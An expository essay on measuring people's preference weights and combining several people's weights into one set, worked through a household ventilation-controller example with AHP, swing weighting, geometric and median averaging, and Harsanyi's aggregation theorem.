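Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), repeats a joke about three baseball umpires to distinguish three views of people's values. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. On the first view, people's values exist in the way body temperature does, and people report them with some error or bias. On the second, people know their values as directly as they know the multiplication table. On the third, people construct their values while answering.

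The failures of procedure invariance make the second view hard to defend. The first view has two versions. Ana may have fixed weights and make random errors, or each method may distort her fixed weights in its own direction, as the 1-to-9 scale seems to do.

Slovic prefers the third view for decisions that are important, complex or unfamiliar. In an experiment he describes, people chose between better air quality and a better computer, and also put a price on each. 41% chose the air but priced the computer higher. His explanation is that choosing makes people look for good reasons, and clean air has nobler ones, while a computer brings a price to mind. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares measuring such preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, and proposes a "building code" to prevent faults in the construction. Constructing a preference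 needn't be irrational. *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) argues that some apparent biases are sensible responses to cues in the situation.

A fourth possibility is that no single weight vector describes Ana. She may be sure that E is better than V, the policy that ventilates hard, and still be unable to rank E against K. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suspected that people with many goals and no common measure for them may have nothing to maximise. Or Ana may be able to rank every policy, but not by a weighted sum, because how much she would pay for warm rooms depends on how fresh the air is.

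The accounts predict different results if the installer keeps asking:

| Account | Same method again | Another method | After she sees the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, random error | Answers scatter around one average | Same average | She settles near that average |
| Fixed weights, method bias | Answers scatter around the method's own average | Average shifts in a predictable direction | She settles on the same weights wherever she started |
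| Constructed weights | Stable only while the cues stay the same | Depends on the cues, even irrelevant ones | Result depends on where she started and who explained it |
| Incomplete preferences | She switches between options she cannot rank | Same options cause trouble | She still can't rank them |
| Non-additive preferences | Stable answers that no weights fit | Weights depend on the levels shown | She says "it depends" |

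An experimenter can distinguish an incomplete preference from indifference by improving one option slightly. If Ana is indifferent between E and K, taking €1 off the bill under E should make her choose E, but if she can't compare them, she still won't be able to choose. The test is less decisive with someone who answers erratically, because €1 would barely change their answers either.

### The same patients on different days

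Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants did up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. Every session repeated the same six comparisons, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. In one of these, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in body weight and how much they could work afterwards.

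In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs, but only 86 to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Only five never switched. Method bias can't explain this, since the method never changed. Haste doesn't explain it well either, because the unusual answers took longer. For the pair above, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual answers.

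People switched mostly when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. This pattern is partly circular, because the researchers fitted the weights to data that included the switched answers. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this problem in a follow-up with 404 people by fitting the weights to other comparisons, and still found more switching on close pairs. Someone with fixed weights and random error would switch in this way, but so might someone who couldn't rank the two patients or was indifferent between them. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice would still matter to the patients.

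Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. For a simulated person who followed a fixed rule, the models agreed on 89%. The researchers take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide. But the simulated person never made a mistake, and a real person who had fixed weights but occasionally slipped would also fall below 89%. A fairer comparison would give the simulated person the error rate found in the repeated pairs.

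Random error should be no worse after two weeks than after two days, so disagreement that grows with time is better evidence of change. Keswani and colleagues found that the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). For 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable, a model trained on one session usually got worse at predicting answers as time went on. Their weights may have drifted, although growing fatigue could have had the same effect. Other participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or had made up their minds. The researchers conclude that choices can't show which explanation is right, so someone has to ask people for their reasons.

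### How much can random error explain?

Random error can reverse a majority if some people answer more erratically than others. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer E to K, and everyone reports their preference correctly 90% of the time when choosing. Then about 58 will choose E. If those who prefer E report correctly only 55% of the time in matching, while the others do so 95% of the time, only about 35 matching answers will favour E, even though nobody's preference has changed.

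O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that if everyone is right more often than not in both tasks, error can't produce a gap of more than 50 percentage points between the two shares. The gap in the traffic problem was 63 points, so by this standard error still can't explain it.

Most experiments on bets are less extreme. O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 of them, and even under strict assumptions about error they could reject stable preferences in only 20%. With the extra information in more recent data, where the same people had both chosen and valued bets, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. People were more cautious when choosing in about half the groups and more cautious when valuing in the other half. This pattern is hard to explain by random error alone or by a fixed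 bias in each method. However, the tests assume that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, and the valuations were somewhat skewed, so some of the rejections may reflect that assumption.

People gave almost the same answer every time to the easy kidney pairs, so none of these results shows that people invent weights from nothing. Ana probably has firm views about some trade-offs and vague ones about others.

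### Asking better questions

The installer could keep only the methods whose questions are about the kind of weight his formula uses, which is the value of a swing. This favours swing weighting, trade-offs and pricing out over a plain question about importance. But the remaining methods can still disagree, and people can answer even the right question badly, as they did when they adjusted too little for ranges in swing weighting. Payne and colleagues say that the right procedure also depends on whether the purpose is design or prediction. On that principle, a shop that wants to predict which policy Ana will pick should observe her choices, while an installer designing a policy she will live with may want her to think about amounts.

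He could also ask for a third ratio as a check, since two are enough to determine three weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recommend such redundant questions for every method, because every method produces errors. The check catches slips but misses any distortion that affects all the answers in the same way. Suppose the true ratios are 2 for cost over comfort, 3 for comfort over air quality and 6 for cost over air quality. If Ana exaggerates by squaring each one, she says 4, 9 and 36, which are still consistent because 4 × 9 = 36. People can also give consistent answers without much thought. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's job experiment, 36 of 373 people gave perfectly consistent trade-offs, and all 36 had said that every attribute was equally important.

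When answers conflict, the analyst can ask the person to withdraw or change some of them. Software can find the smallest set of answers to delete, but Salo and Hämäläinen (2004), in *Preference Programming*, warn that it may delete the ones she is surest of. The analyst can instead show her, before each question, which answers would fit her earlier ones. This prevents conflicts, but gives her first answers a lot of influence and hides disagreements that might have revealed a mistake.

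The installer could instead show Ana that removing all the uncomfortable hours is worth €60 a month to her according to her swing weights, but €20 according to AHP. Most people can say something useful about such a gap, but they may not close it. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's real-money experiment, students often reversed their preferences even after hearing their earlier answers.

If Ana revises her weights, she may have corrected an error or simply accepted the installer's view of the problem. Agreement between her final answers and the formula doesn't show which happened, because she could reach it by giving up. Slovic describes a similar worry about informed consent in medicine, raised by the philosopher Douglas MacLean. A doctor who explains the options helps to construct the patient's preferences, and has to do so without dominating the patient. An experimenter could test how serious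 the problem is by starting some people with swing weights and others with AHP, using different analysts, and checking whether their revised weights converge.

### Averaging and correcting for bias

Averaging Ana's two sets gives 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, which makes E her best policy. If her errors are independent, the average will usually be closer to her fixed weights than a single set. But it also averages the methods' biases, and it depends on which methods the installer used. If he adds direct rating and it gives the same weights as swing weighting, the weight on cost drops to 0.52, although the two methods may agree only because Ana has the same habit of answering in both, which the average then counts twice.

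He could give the less variable method more influence. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' data, choices were about twice as variable as valuations, which would favour valuations if neither method were biased. But the amount of variability doesn't show whether either method is biased.

A statistical model can estimate bias if many people answer by several methods. For cost and comfort, for example, it might assume

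log(reported ratio) = θ_p + b_m + error,

where θ_p is the logarithm of person p's true ratio and b_m is the bias of method m. The difficulty is that adding 0.5 to every θ_p and subtracting 0.5 from every b_m leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore show how far the methods differ, but not which one is right. To fix the level, the analyst has to assume that one method is unbiased, or that the biases cancel out, or find a task with a known answer, as Bottomley and Doyle did with the lengths of bars. A correction that works for bars may not work for comfort. And if Ana constructs her weights while answering, θ_p doesn't refer to anything.

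### Keeping a set of weights

In preference programming, which Salo and Hämäläinen review, the analyst keeps every weight vector that fits what the person has said, rather than choosing one too early. The person can rank two objectives, or say that one is worth between one and three times as much as another. Each such statement excludes some of these vectors.

Suppose Ana accepts that the full swing in the bill is worth between one and three times the full swing in comfort, a range that covers both her earlier answers. She also says comfort is worth between one and three times as much as air quality. These statements define a four-sided region of possible weights. The table shows how the policies score at its corners, where M is the middle course.

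| Cost, comfort, air quality | E | K | V | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.433 | 0.483 | 0.467 | **0.500** |
| 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 | 0.529 | **0.550** | 0.314 | 0.500 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | **0.660** | 0.370 | 0.320 | 0.500 |
| 0.69, 0.23, 0.08 | **0.746** | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.500 |

Scores change linearly with the weights, so a policy that beats another at all four corners beats it everywhere in the region. M beats V at every corner, so the installer can drop V. Each of the other three policies is best for some weights in the region.

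One more question may now be enough. If Ana says that getting rid of all the uncomfortable hours is worth no more than €40 a month to her, her weight on cost must be at least 1.5 times her weight on comfort. E is then best for every remaining weight vector, so the installer doesn't need to know her exact weights.

If Ana can't answer, the installer needs a decision rule. He could choose the policy with the highest worst-case score, which is M at 0.500. Or he could choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to whichever policy is best for her. That loss is at most 0.067 for E, 0.246 for M and 0.358 for K, so this rule selects E. At the corner where E's loss is largest, it is worth €12 a month to Ana, which gives the installer an idea of how much effort another question is worth.

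The second rule has the odd property that adding a new option can change its choice between the existing ones. In an example from Salo and Hämäläinen, nothing is known about the weights of two objectives, and option A scores 0.4 and 0.6 on them while B scores 0.6 and 0.3. The largest possible loss is 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, so the rule selects A. Adding an option C with scores of 0.8 and 0.1 raises A's largest loss to 0.4 and leaves B's at 0.3, so the rule then selects B.

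Other rules need a typical weight vector or a probability for each possible vector. *PREF-XAI* (2026) samples 10,000 weight vectors that fit a person's ranking, and can use all of them or their average. This treats every compatible vector as equally likely, which may not be true. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) uses the worst case over a range of plausible weights in studies of an outpatient clinic and an emergency department. Salo and Hämäläinen report simulations in which weights near the centre of the set lost the least value. They note that the simulated intervals were symmetrical around the true ratios, which favoured the centre.

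Wide intervals often leave too many options, but narrowing them makes conflicts more likely. Each interval also requires two numbers from the respondent. The set can miss the true weights if all the methods behind it share a bias. If a weighted sum doesn't describe how Ana trades off objectives, no weight vector in the set is right.

A perfect fit doesn't rule that out. *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* (2026) fits a person's ranking of four options with a formula that combines a weighted sum with a term for the worst weighted shortfall. The formula reproduces the ranking exactly whether the two parts share one set of weights or each have their own. To test whether Ana adds the objectives together, the installer would have to ask her to trade cost against comfort at several levels of air quality.

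### Do errors matter if the choice stays the same?

All this effort may be wasted if it doesn't change the policy Ana gets, and most people in the job experiment had the same top job under all five methods. Shkurina (2026) tested this in *Does better weight estimation mean better decisions?*, using simulated people whose true weights she knew. Each ranked between three and ten criteria, sometimes swapping neighbours by mistake, and a simple method converted the ranking into weights. A second version of the method then moved each weight up or down by a standard amount. Shkurina simulated 100,000 decisions for each setting, each with ten options with random scores.

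With three criteria and few mistakes, the correction cut the average error in a weight from 0.113 to 0.036 and raised the share of correct top choices from 76% to 92%. With ten criteria, it cut the error from 0.033 to 0.017 and raised the share from 74.5% to 86.5%. An error of about 0.03 is thus much more serious with ten criteria, where the average weight is 0.1. Across all numbers of criteria, when mistakes were few and scores were weighted sums, the correction fixed 60% of the wrong choices and made about 1% of the right ones wrong.

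Real corrections would do less well because the simulated person always knew whether each weight was too high or too low, so Shkurina presents the results as an upper limit. The results still show that better weights can lead to noticeably better choices when there are many varied options.

Her measures record whether the best option changed and how far the ranking moved, but not how much value the person lost. Ana would lose value worth €3 a month if her swing weights are right and the installer chooses E instead of K, but €31 a month if her AHP weights are right and he chooses K instead of E.

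Inaccurate weights that select the best policy today may also select a worse one when new options appear. Suppose weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 describe Ana well, but the controller uses her AHP weights. Both sets rank E first among the four policies. If the installer offers a fifth policy that scores 0.7 on cost, 0.95 on comfort and 0.3 on air quality, Ana would prefer it to E by 0.735 to 0.670. The controller would stay with E, and she would lose the equivalent of €6.50 a month.

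## How can several people's weights be combined into one set?

Suppose the installer has settled on one weight vector for each member of the household. The weights for cost, comfort and air quality are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for Ana, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for Ben and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) for Chloe. The controller accepts only one vector, so the installer needs an aggregation rule, which is a procedure for combining several people's weights into one set. The usual rules are all averages of some kind, but extreme weights affect them very differently.

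### Three averages

The arithmetic mean adds the three people's weights for an objective and divides by three. For cost, this gives (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1)/3 = 0.3. The averaged weights sum to 1 because each person's weights do.

The geometric mean of three people's weights for an objective is the cube root of their product. For cost, this is the cube root of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.229. Comfort gets 0.330 and air quality 0.241. These sum to only 0.8, so the installer divides each by the total.

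The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the three weights for each objective. This gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 0.7, so they also need rescaling.

| Rule | Cost | Comfort | Air quality | Score of K | Score of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.300 | 0.367 | 0.333 | 0.510 | 0.500 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.286 | 0.413 | 0.301 | 0.545 | 0.500 |
| Median, rescaled | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.557 | 0.500 |

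Policy K, which keeps the rooms warm, wins under every rule, with the middle course M second.

Each rule finds the weights closest to the three people's weights, but each defines "closest" differently. The arithmetic mean minimises the sum of squared differences between weights. The geometric mean minimises the sum of squared differences between the logarithms of ratios, so doubling a ratio counts as the same error as halving it. The median minimises the sum of absolute differences, but only before the weights are rescaled.

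If the weights must sum to 1, the lowest possible sum of absolute differences is 1.8, and many weight vectors reach it. They include the rescaled median, the arithmetic mean, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which selects the energy-saving policy E, and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which selects V, the policy that ventilates hard. Dividing the medians by their total is therefore a convention for choosing among vectors that meet the criterion equally well.

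### Zeros and extreme answers

The table shows the group's weight on air quality in two cases. In the first, Ana gives air quality no weight and splits her weight two to one between cost and comfort. In the second, Chloe gives air quality 0.98 and cost and comfort 0.01 each.

| Rule | Original answers | Ana gives it zero | Chloe gives it 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.427 |
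| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.301 | 0 | 0.542 |
| Median, rescaled | 0.286 | 0.273 | 0.286 |

Under the geometric mean, if one person gives an objective a weight of zero, it is removed for everyone, however much the others care about it. Very small weights have a similar but milder effect. If one of three people cuts a weight from 0.1 to 0.01, the arithmetic mean falls by 0.03, while the geometric mean before rescaling falls by more than half. Chloe has so much influence over the geometric mean because her two weights of 0.01 lower the combined weights for cost and comfort, and rescaling then raises the weight for air quality.

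The median doesn't move when Chloe's weights become more extreme, because her weight for air quality was already the highest in the group and her other two weights were already the lowest. This makes median-based rules attractive where people might misreport. The median would also be the same if she had given air quality only 0.5.

Some respondents do give zero weights. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, obtained swing weights from 11 stakeholders in the future energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum. One gave energy diversity a weight of zero because more kinds of technology would require more staff. Staffing was already a separate objective, so this person may have counted one drawback twice. Another declined to weight the environmental objectives, saying that long professional experience made general statements difficult. If an analyst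 had entered that refusal as zeros and taken a geometric mean, the environmental objectives would have had a combined weight of zero, whatever the other 10 people gave them. Bergup and colleagues avoided this problem because they kept each person's weights separate.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) combined 26 people's weights for six goals of heart allocation by taking the arithmetic mean. One goal was the transplant rate among patients whose blood type or antibodies make a match harder to find. Its mean weight was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since no weight can be negative, a spread this large suggests that a few people gave the goal very high weights, and the median would probably have been lower than the mean.

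Zilberstein and colleagues give a practical reason for using the mean, as well as a welfare argument. If each person's estimated weight vector is within some distance of their true one, the average of the estimates is within that same distance of the average of the true vectors.

### Giving everyone the same total

An analyst has to put everyone's weights on a common scale before averaging them. Zilberstein and colleagues define their mean for weights whose squares sum to 1, and note that weights summing to 1 would also work. The choice affects how much each person counts. When the squares sum to 1, someone who cares about only one of six goals has weights that total 1. Someone who cares equally about all six has weights of 0.41 each, which total 2.45, and so counts more than twice as much in the average. In the household the effect is small, and the mean becomes (0.304, 0.373, 0.323).

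The geometric mean avoids this choice. Multiplying all of one person's weights by a constant multiplies every objective's geometric mean by the same factor, and rescaling the combined weights removes that factor.

Rescaling also matters when the list of objectives changes. *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices* (Barzilai and Golany, 1991) discusses a well-known AHP example in which adding a new option reverses the order of two old ones, although nobody has changed a comparison between them. The same can happen to objectives. Suppose the installer adds noise to the household's list. Ana and Ben give it 0.1, Chloe gives it 0.5, and all three keep the ratios between their other weights. The arithmetic mean falls from 0.300 to 0.257 for cost and from 0.333 to 0.207 for air quality, so air quality no longer outweighs cost. Under the geometric mean, the ratio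 between them stays at 0.95.

Barzilai and Golany treat such reversals as a defect and prove that a weighted geometric mean of ratios avoids them. But the reversal in the household makes sense if everyone has the same amount of influence to distribute, because Chloe puts half of hers on noise and has less left for air quality.

### Averaging pairwise comparisons

In AHP, an analyst can average people's answers before calculating any weights. The arithmetic mean doesn't work here because the result depends on which objective is compared with the other. Ana's weights imply that cost is 2 times as important as comfort, Ben's imply 1/3 and Chloe's 1/2. The mean is 0.94, which makes the two objectives almost equal. If comfort is compared with cost instead, the ratios are 1/2, 3 and 2, and their mean of 1.83 makes comfort nearly twice as important. The geometric means are 0.69 and 1.44, which agree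 because they are reciprocals.

Aczél and Saaty proved in 1983 that a short list of conditions singles out the geometric mean. Saaty (1999), in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, states them as follows, for a rule f that combines the judgements x_1, …, x_n of n people:

- **Separability:** the same function g transforms each person's judgement, and a continuous operation such as addition or multiplication then combines the results.
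- **Unanimity:** if everyone gives the judgement x, the group's judgement is x.
- **Homogeneity:** if everyone's ratio becomes u times as large, so does the group's.
- **Reciprocity:** f(1/x_1, …, 1/x_n) = 1/f(x_1, …, x_n).

The first three conditions allow the geometric mean and the power means, a family that includes the arithmetic mean. Adding reciprocity leaves only the geometric mean, even if reciprocity holds for only one set of judgements that are not all equal. Aczél and Alsina later proved a version for people with unequal influence, which gives the weighted geometric mean.

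Separability does more than its technical appearance suggests. With an odd number of people, the median satisfies the other three conditions, so only separability excludes it. Dijkstra (2011), in *On the extraction of weights from pairwise comparison matrices*, offers a more persuasive reason to prefer the geometric mean, which is that consistent people should produce a consistent group. Suppose σ(a, b) combines the judgements a and b of two experts about one pair. If each expert's ratios multiply correctly along a chain of comparisons, the combined ratios must do so too:

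σ(x_1, y_1) × σ(x_2, y_2) = σ(x_1x_2, y_1y_2).

Taking logarithms turns this into an equation about sums, whose continuous solutions are linear. If the result must also lie between the two judgements, and equal them when they agree, the only solutions are

σ(a, b) = a^θ b^(1−θ), with θ between 0 and 1.

This is a weighted geometric mean in which θ is the first expert's share of influence. The median fails the test. In the household, the median ratio is 1/2 for cost over comfort and 3 for comfort over air quality. Together these imply a ratio of 1.5 for cost over air quality, but the median for that pair is 1.

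Both arguments assume that the group's judgement on a pair depends only on people's judgements of that pair. The arithmetic mean of finished weights breaks this assumption, because the group's ratio of cost to comfort then also depends on how much weight each person puts on air quality. The theorems therefore show how to average ratios, but they don't rule out averaging finished weights.

### Before or after calculating the weights

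*Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Forman and Peniwati, 1996, the conference version of a 1998 journal article) compares two procedures. Aggregating individual judgements means merging everyone's pairwise comparisons into one group matrix and calculating results from that. Aggregating individual priorities means calculating each person's results and then averaging them. Forman and Peniwati recommend the first for people who pool their judgements on behalf of an organisation, and the second for people who act for themselves and have different values. On this advice, the installer should calculate Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's results separately.

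The order doesn't affect the weights if he uses geometric means throughout. Each objective's weight would then be proportional to the geometric mean of its row in the matrix, instead of coming from the eigenvector. With three objectives, the two methods always give the same weights. With more, they can differ when answers are inconsistent, and the order can then matter if he uses the eigenvector. *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026) gives an example with two people and five items, in which every judgement is 1, 2 or 1/2. Each person's eigenvector puts item 1 first, with 23.1% against 22.4% for item 2. The eigenvector of the merged matrix puts item 2 first, with 23.1% against 22.7% for item 1. The differences are tiny, and Bozóki and Csató report that nobody has yet studied how often such reversals occur.

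A larger problem can arise when people use AHP to judge the options as well as the objectives, because merging their judgements can reverse a ranking they all share. Forman and Peniwati describe three people comparing options A1 and A2 on three equally weighted criteria. On the first criterion, two people judge A2 twice as good and the third judges A1 99 times as good, so the geometric mean of their judgements is 2.9 to 1 in favour of A1. The second criterion is the same, except that the extreme judgement comes from someone else. On the third, everyone judges A2 nine times as good. A2 scores higher overall for each person, but A1 scores higher once their judgements are merged.

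This violates the Pareto principle, under which a group should not rank one option above another when all its members prefer the other. The example depends on an extreme judgement of 99, far above AHP's usual limit of 9. Forman and Peniwati reply that the principle is irrelevant when members have given up their own preferences for the good of an organisation. Three housemates who all wanted A2 would probably not accept that argument.

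Van Den Honert and Lootsma, in *Group preference aggregation in the multiplicative AHP*, attribute the problem to how the analyst models the group's decision, and propose a geometric procedure that satisfies the social choice axioms. The multiplicative AHP multiplies an option's scores across criteria instead of adding them. With multiplication, the person who gave the judgement of 99 would prefer A1, so the three people would no longer be unanimous. This does not help the installer, because the installer's controller adds the scores.

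Averaging each person's final scores for the options, as Forman and Peniwati recommend for people with different values, satisfies the Pareto principle, but taking a geometric mean of people's weights on objectives may not. Suppose two neighbours have the weights (0.79, 0.01, 0.20) and (0.01, 0.79, 0.20). One policy scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 on the three objectives, and another scores 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0. Both neighbours prefer the first policy, by 0.62 to 0.44. The rescaled geometric mean of their weights is about (0.24, 0.24, 0.53), which ranks the second policy higher, by 0.67 to 0.49. Most of the combined weight falls on the third objective, air quality, because it is the only one to which neither neighbour gave a tiny weight.

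### Talking it over

The installer could ask the household to agree on one set of weights instead of calculating an average. Discussion is most useful when people disagree about facts. If Ben gave air quality a low weight because he didn't know what 1,400 parts per million of carbon dioxide feels like, Chloe could tell him. But if he knows and would still rather be warm, more discussion may only show who gives in first.

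Peniwati (1999), in *An Unifying Theory for Social Choice and Synergitic Group Decision Making*, says that combining judgements across a large population is fundamentally different from combining them within a team that works together. Saaty sees no need to force consensus, since the geometric mean can combine judgements that still differ. The installer can use both discussion and averaging by collecting weights privately, showing everyone the differences, and letting people revise their answers before he averages them. He can also compare each person's first and revised answers to see how much the discussion changed them.

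The household might agree on a policy without agreeing on weights. All three rank M second, and Ana and Chloe both prefer it to K.

### Counting people or counting groups

All these averages can give some people more influence than others. Saaty argues that those who know more should count for more, and suggests judging members on qualities such as expertise and experience. Forman and Peniwati ask who would make those judgements. If the members rate each other, somebody must still decide how much each member's ratings count. Ramanathan and Ganesh proposed finding a set of influences such that averaging the members' ratings, weighted by those influences, gives the same influences back. Forman and Peniwati object that a member's influence over the ratings need not equal their influence over the decision.

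Expertise is a better reason to give someone more influence over questions of fact than over preferences. A ventilation engineer knows more than Ben about carbon dioxide, but not about how much Ben minds a cold bedroom.

When people belong to groups, the analyst also has to choose between counting people equally and counting groups equally, as American officials did when they set weights for lung allocation. If group g has n_g members and a share α_g of the total influence, the combined weight vector is

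w = Σ_g α_g × (mean weight vector of group g),

and each member has influence α_g/n_g. Suppose ten people share a building, and six have Ana's weights, three have Ben's and one has Chloe's. If the installer counts people equally, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and E wins with 0.525 to K's 0.514. If he counts the three groups equally, K wins with 0.510, but the lone resident with Chloe's weights has six times as much influence as each resident with Ana's.

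Counting respondents equally can be just as arbitrary if the sample doesn't match the population. On the Bochum campus, which has 37,600 students, the final interviews included four people from the university administration and two student representatives. Counting each person equally would have given the administration twice the students' influence.

When each group counts equally, the combined weights depend on how the analyst defines the groups. Treating the administration's four departments as separate groups increases its influence, much as dividing an objective into parts increases its weight. Members of the same group may also disagree. When Bergup and colleagues sorted stakeholders by how they ranked 691 possible energy systems, the clusters did not match the institutional groups. A group's average can therefore describe a position that few of its members hold.

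### One person's method, everybody's policy

The choice of elicitation method matters more once people's weights are combined. Suppose the installer questions Ana using a method that produces wider ratios, and records her weights as (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) instead of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The ratio of her cost weight to her comfort weight rises from 2 to 5.3. A change this large is realistic, because in Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's job experiment the average ratio between the top two objectives was nearly three times as large under AHP's standard scale as under swing weighting.

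For Ana alone, the change is harmless. E is her best policy under both sets of weights, and her whole ranking stays the same. But the household's policy can change even though Ben and Chloe have given the same answers as before:

| Rule | K, Ana at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | K, Ana at (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) | Policy chosen after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.510 | 0.469 | M |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.545 | 0.511 | K |
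| Median, rescaled | 0.557 | 0.483 | M |

M always scores 0.500, so under the arithmetic mean the controller switches from K to M. It also switches under the median, even though the median resists extreme answers. Ana's 0.3 was the middle weight for comfort, so when it falls to 0.15, the median drops to Chloe's 0.2. The geometric mean still favors K in this example, but by a much smaller margin.

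Experiments that check only whether a person's first choice stays the same when the method changes can therefore miss a difference that matters to a group. Ana would pass this check, but an average uses the sizes of her weights as well as her ranking, so the method's exaggeration affects the group's weights and Ben loses his favourite policy.

Using the same method with everyone reduces the danger. If a method squared every ratio for all three people, the arithmetic mean would be about (0.297, 0.363, 0.340), and K would still win with 0.507. The exaggerations nearly cancel because each person favours a different objective, but they would not if the method affected Ana more than the others, or if most of the household shared her priorities.

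The installer can also calculate how large an error would change the result. If comfort and air quality stay weighted three to one, M overtakes K under the arithmetic mean once Ana's weight on cost exceeds about 0.65. At that weight, the full swing in comfort is worth about €24 a month to her, compared with €30 under her original weights. Before he programs the controller, he should ask her whether she would pay more or less than €24 a month for that swing.

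## When is averaging weights justified?

If Ana confirms her original weights, the arithmetic mean of the household's weights selects K (the policy that keeps the rooms warm) over M (the middle course), by 0.510 to 0.500. Ana and Chloe both prefer M, so they may ask the installer why he averaged the weights. Welfare economics offers a good justification, but it depends on an assumption about how one person's gains compare with another's.

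### Averaging weights adds up people's scores

If person p puts weight w_pi on objective i, and w̄_i is the mean of n people's weights on it, then for any policy x

Σ_i w̄_i v_i(x) = (1/n) Σ_p Σ_i w_pi v_i(x) = (1/n) Σ_p V_p(x).

So a policy's score under the mean weights is the mean of its scores for each person. K scores 0.445 for Ana, 0.69 for Ben and 0.395 for Chloe, so it scores 0.510 under the mean weights. A controller with the mean weights therefore picks the policy with the highest total of individual scores, as a utilitarian would.

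Averaging the weights also preserves unanimous preferences. If one policy scores higher than another under every person's weights, its total score across people is higher, so it also scores higher under the mean weights. The rescaled geometric mean did not preserve the two neighbours' shared preference.

The equation holds only if everyone shares the same scaled scores v_i. If a cut from €120 to €90 gave Ben 70% of the value of the whole cut to €60, but gave Ana 50%, they would differ in more than their weights. The installer would have to add up their scores for each policy instead.

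### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the sum from premises that don't mention adding. They concern lotteries, which give each outcome with a stated probability. A person who maximises expected utility assigns a number, called a utility, to each outcome and prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average. The premises are:

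- Each person maximises expected utility.
- The group, or an impartial observer acting for it, also maximises expected utility.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The theorem then implies that the group's utility is W = Σ_p β_p U_p + γ, where U_p is person p's utility, β_p is the weight on that person and γ is a constant.

*A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2018) builds on a version of the theorem that has a short proof. If each person has the same utility for two lotteries, the group is indifferent between them, so W depends only on the list of people's utilities. Suppose a coin, fair or biased, decides which of two lotteries to play. Each person's utility for this mixture is the average of her utilities for the two lotteries, weighted by the coin's probabilities, and the same is true of the group's utility.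 W therefore turns every mixture of inputs into the same mixture of outputs, so it must be a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant.

In the household, V_p takes the place of U_p, and a weighted sum of the V_p is also a weighted sum of cost, comfort and air quality. The group's weight vector must therefore be a weighted average of the three people's vectors, in proportions set by the β_p. The geometric mean gave air quality a weight of 0.53 when both neighbours had given it 0.20, which no weighted average of their weights could do.

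For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the geometric mean happens to be a mixture. It gives the same weights as an arithmetic mean that counts Ana at 28%, Ben at 46% and Chloe at 26%. The rescaled median counts them at 27%, 50% and 23%. Both rules favoured K more strongly than the equal-share arithmetic mean did because they gave more influence to Ben, whose favourite is K.

### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's premises barely constrain the β_p, and some could even be zero or negative. They are all positive if we strengthen the premises so that the group must prefer one lottery to another whenever it leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. The β_p may also not be unique. With four people and three objectives, at least one person's scores are a combination of the others', so different sets of β_p give the same group ranking.

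Amartya Sen raised a more serious problem, which d'Aspremont and Mongin discuss. If the β_p depend on the utilities the group is adding up, the formula isn't really utilitarian. The geometric mean has this defect. Nobody decided that Ben should count for 46%, and the figure changes whenever someone's answers change.

d'Aspremont and Mongin solve this by requiring one rule to cover every way of putting numbers on the same preferences. They then add anonymity, the condition that the group is indifferent when two people swap utility levels. Under their conditions all the β_p must be equal. But anonymity helps only if a utility of 0.6 means the same for Ben as for Chloe. It tells the installer to treat equal gains equally, without telling him which gains are equal.

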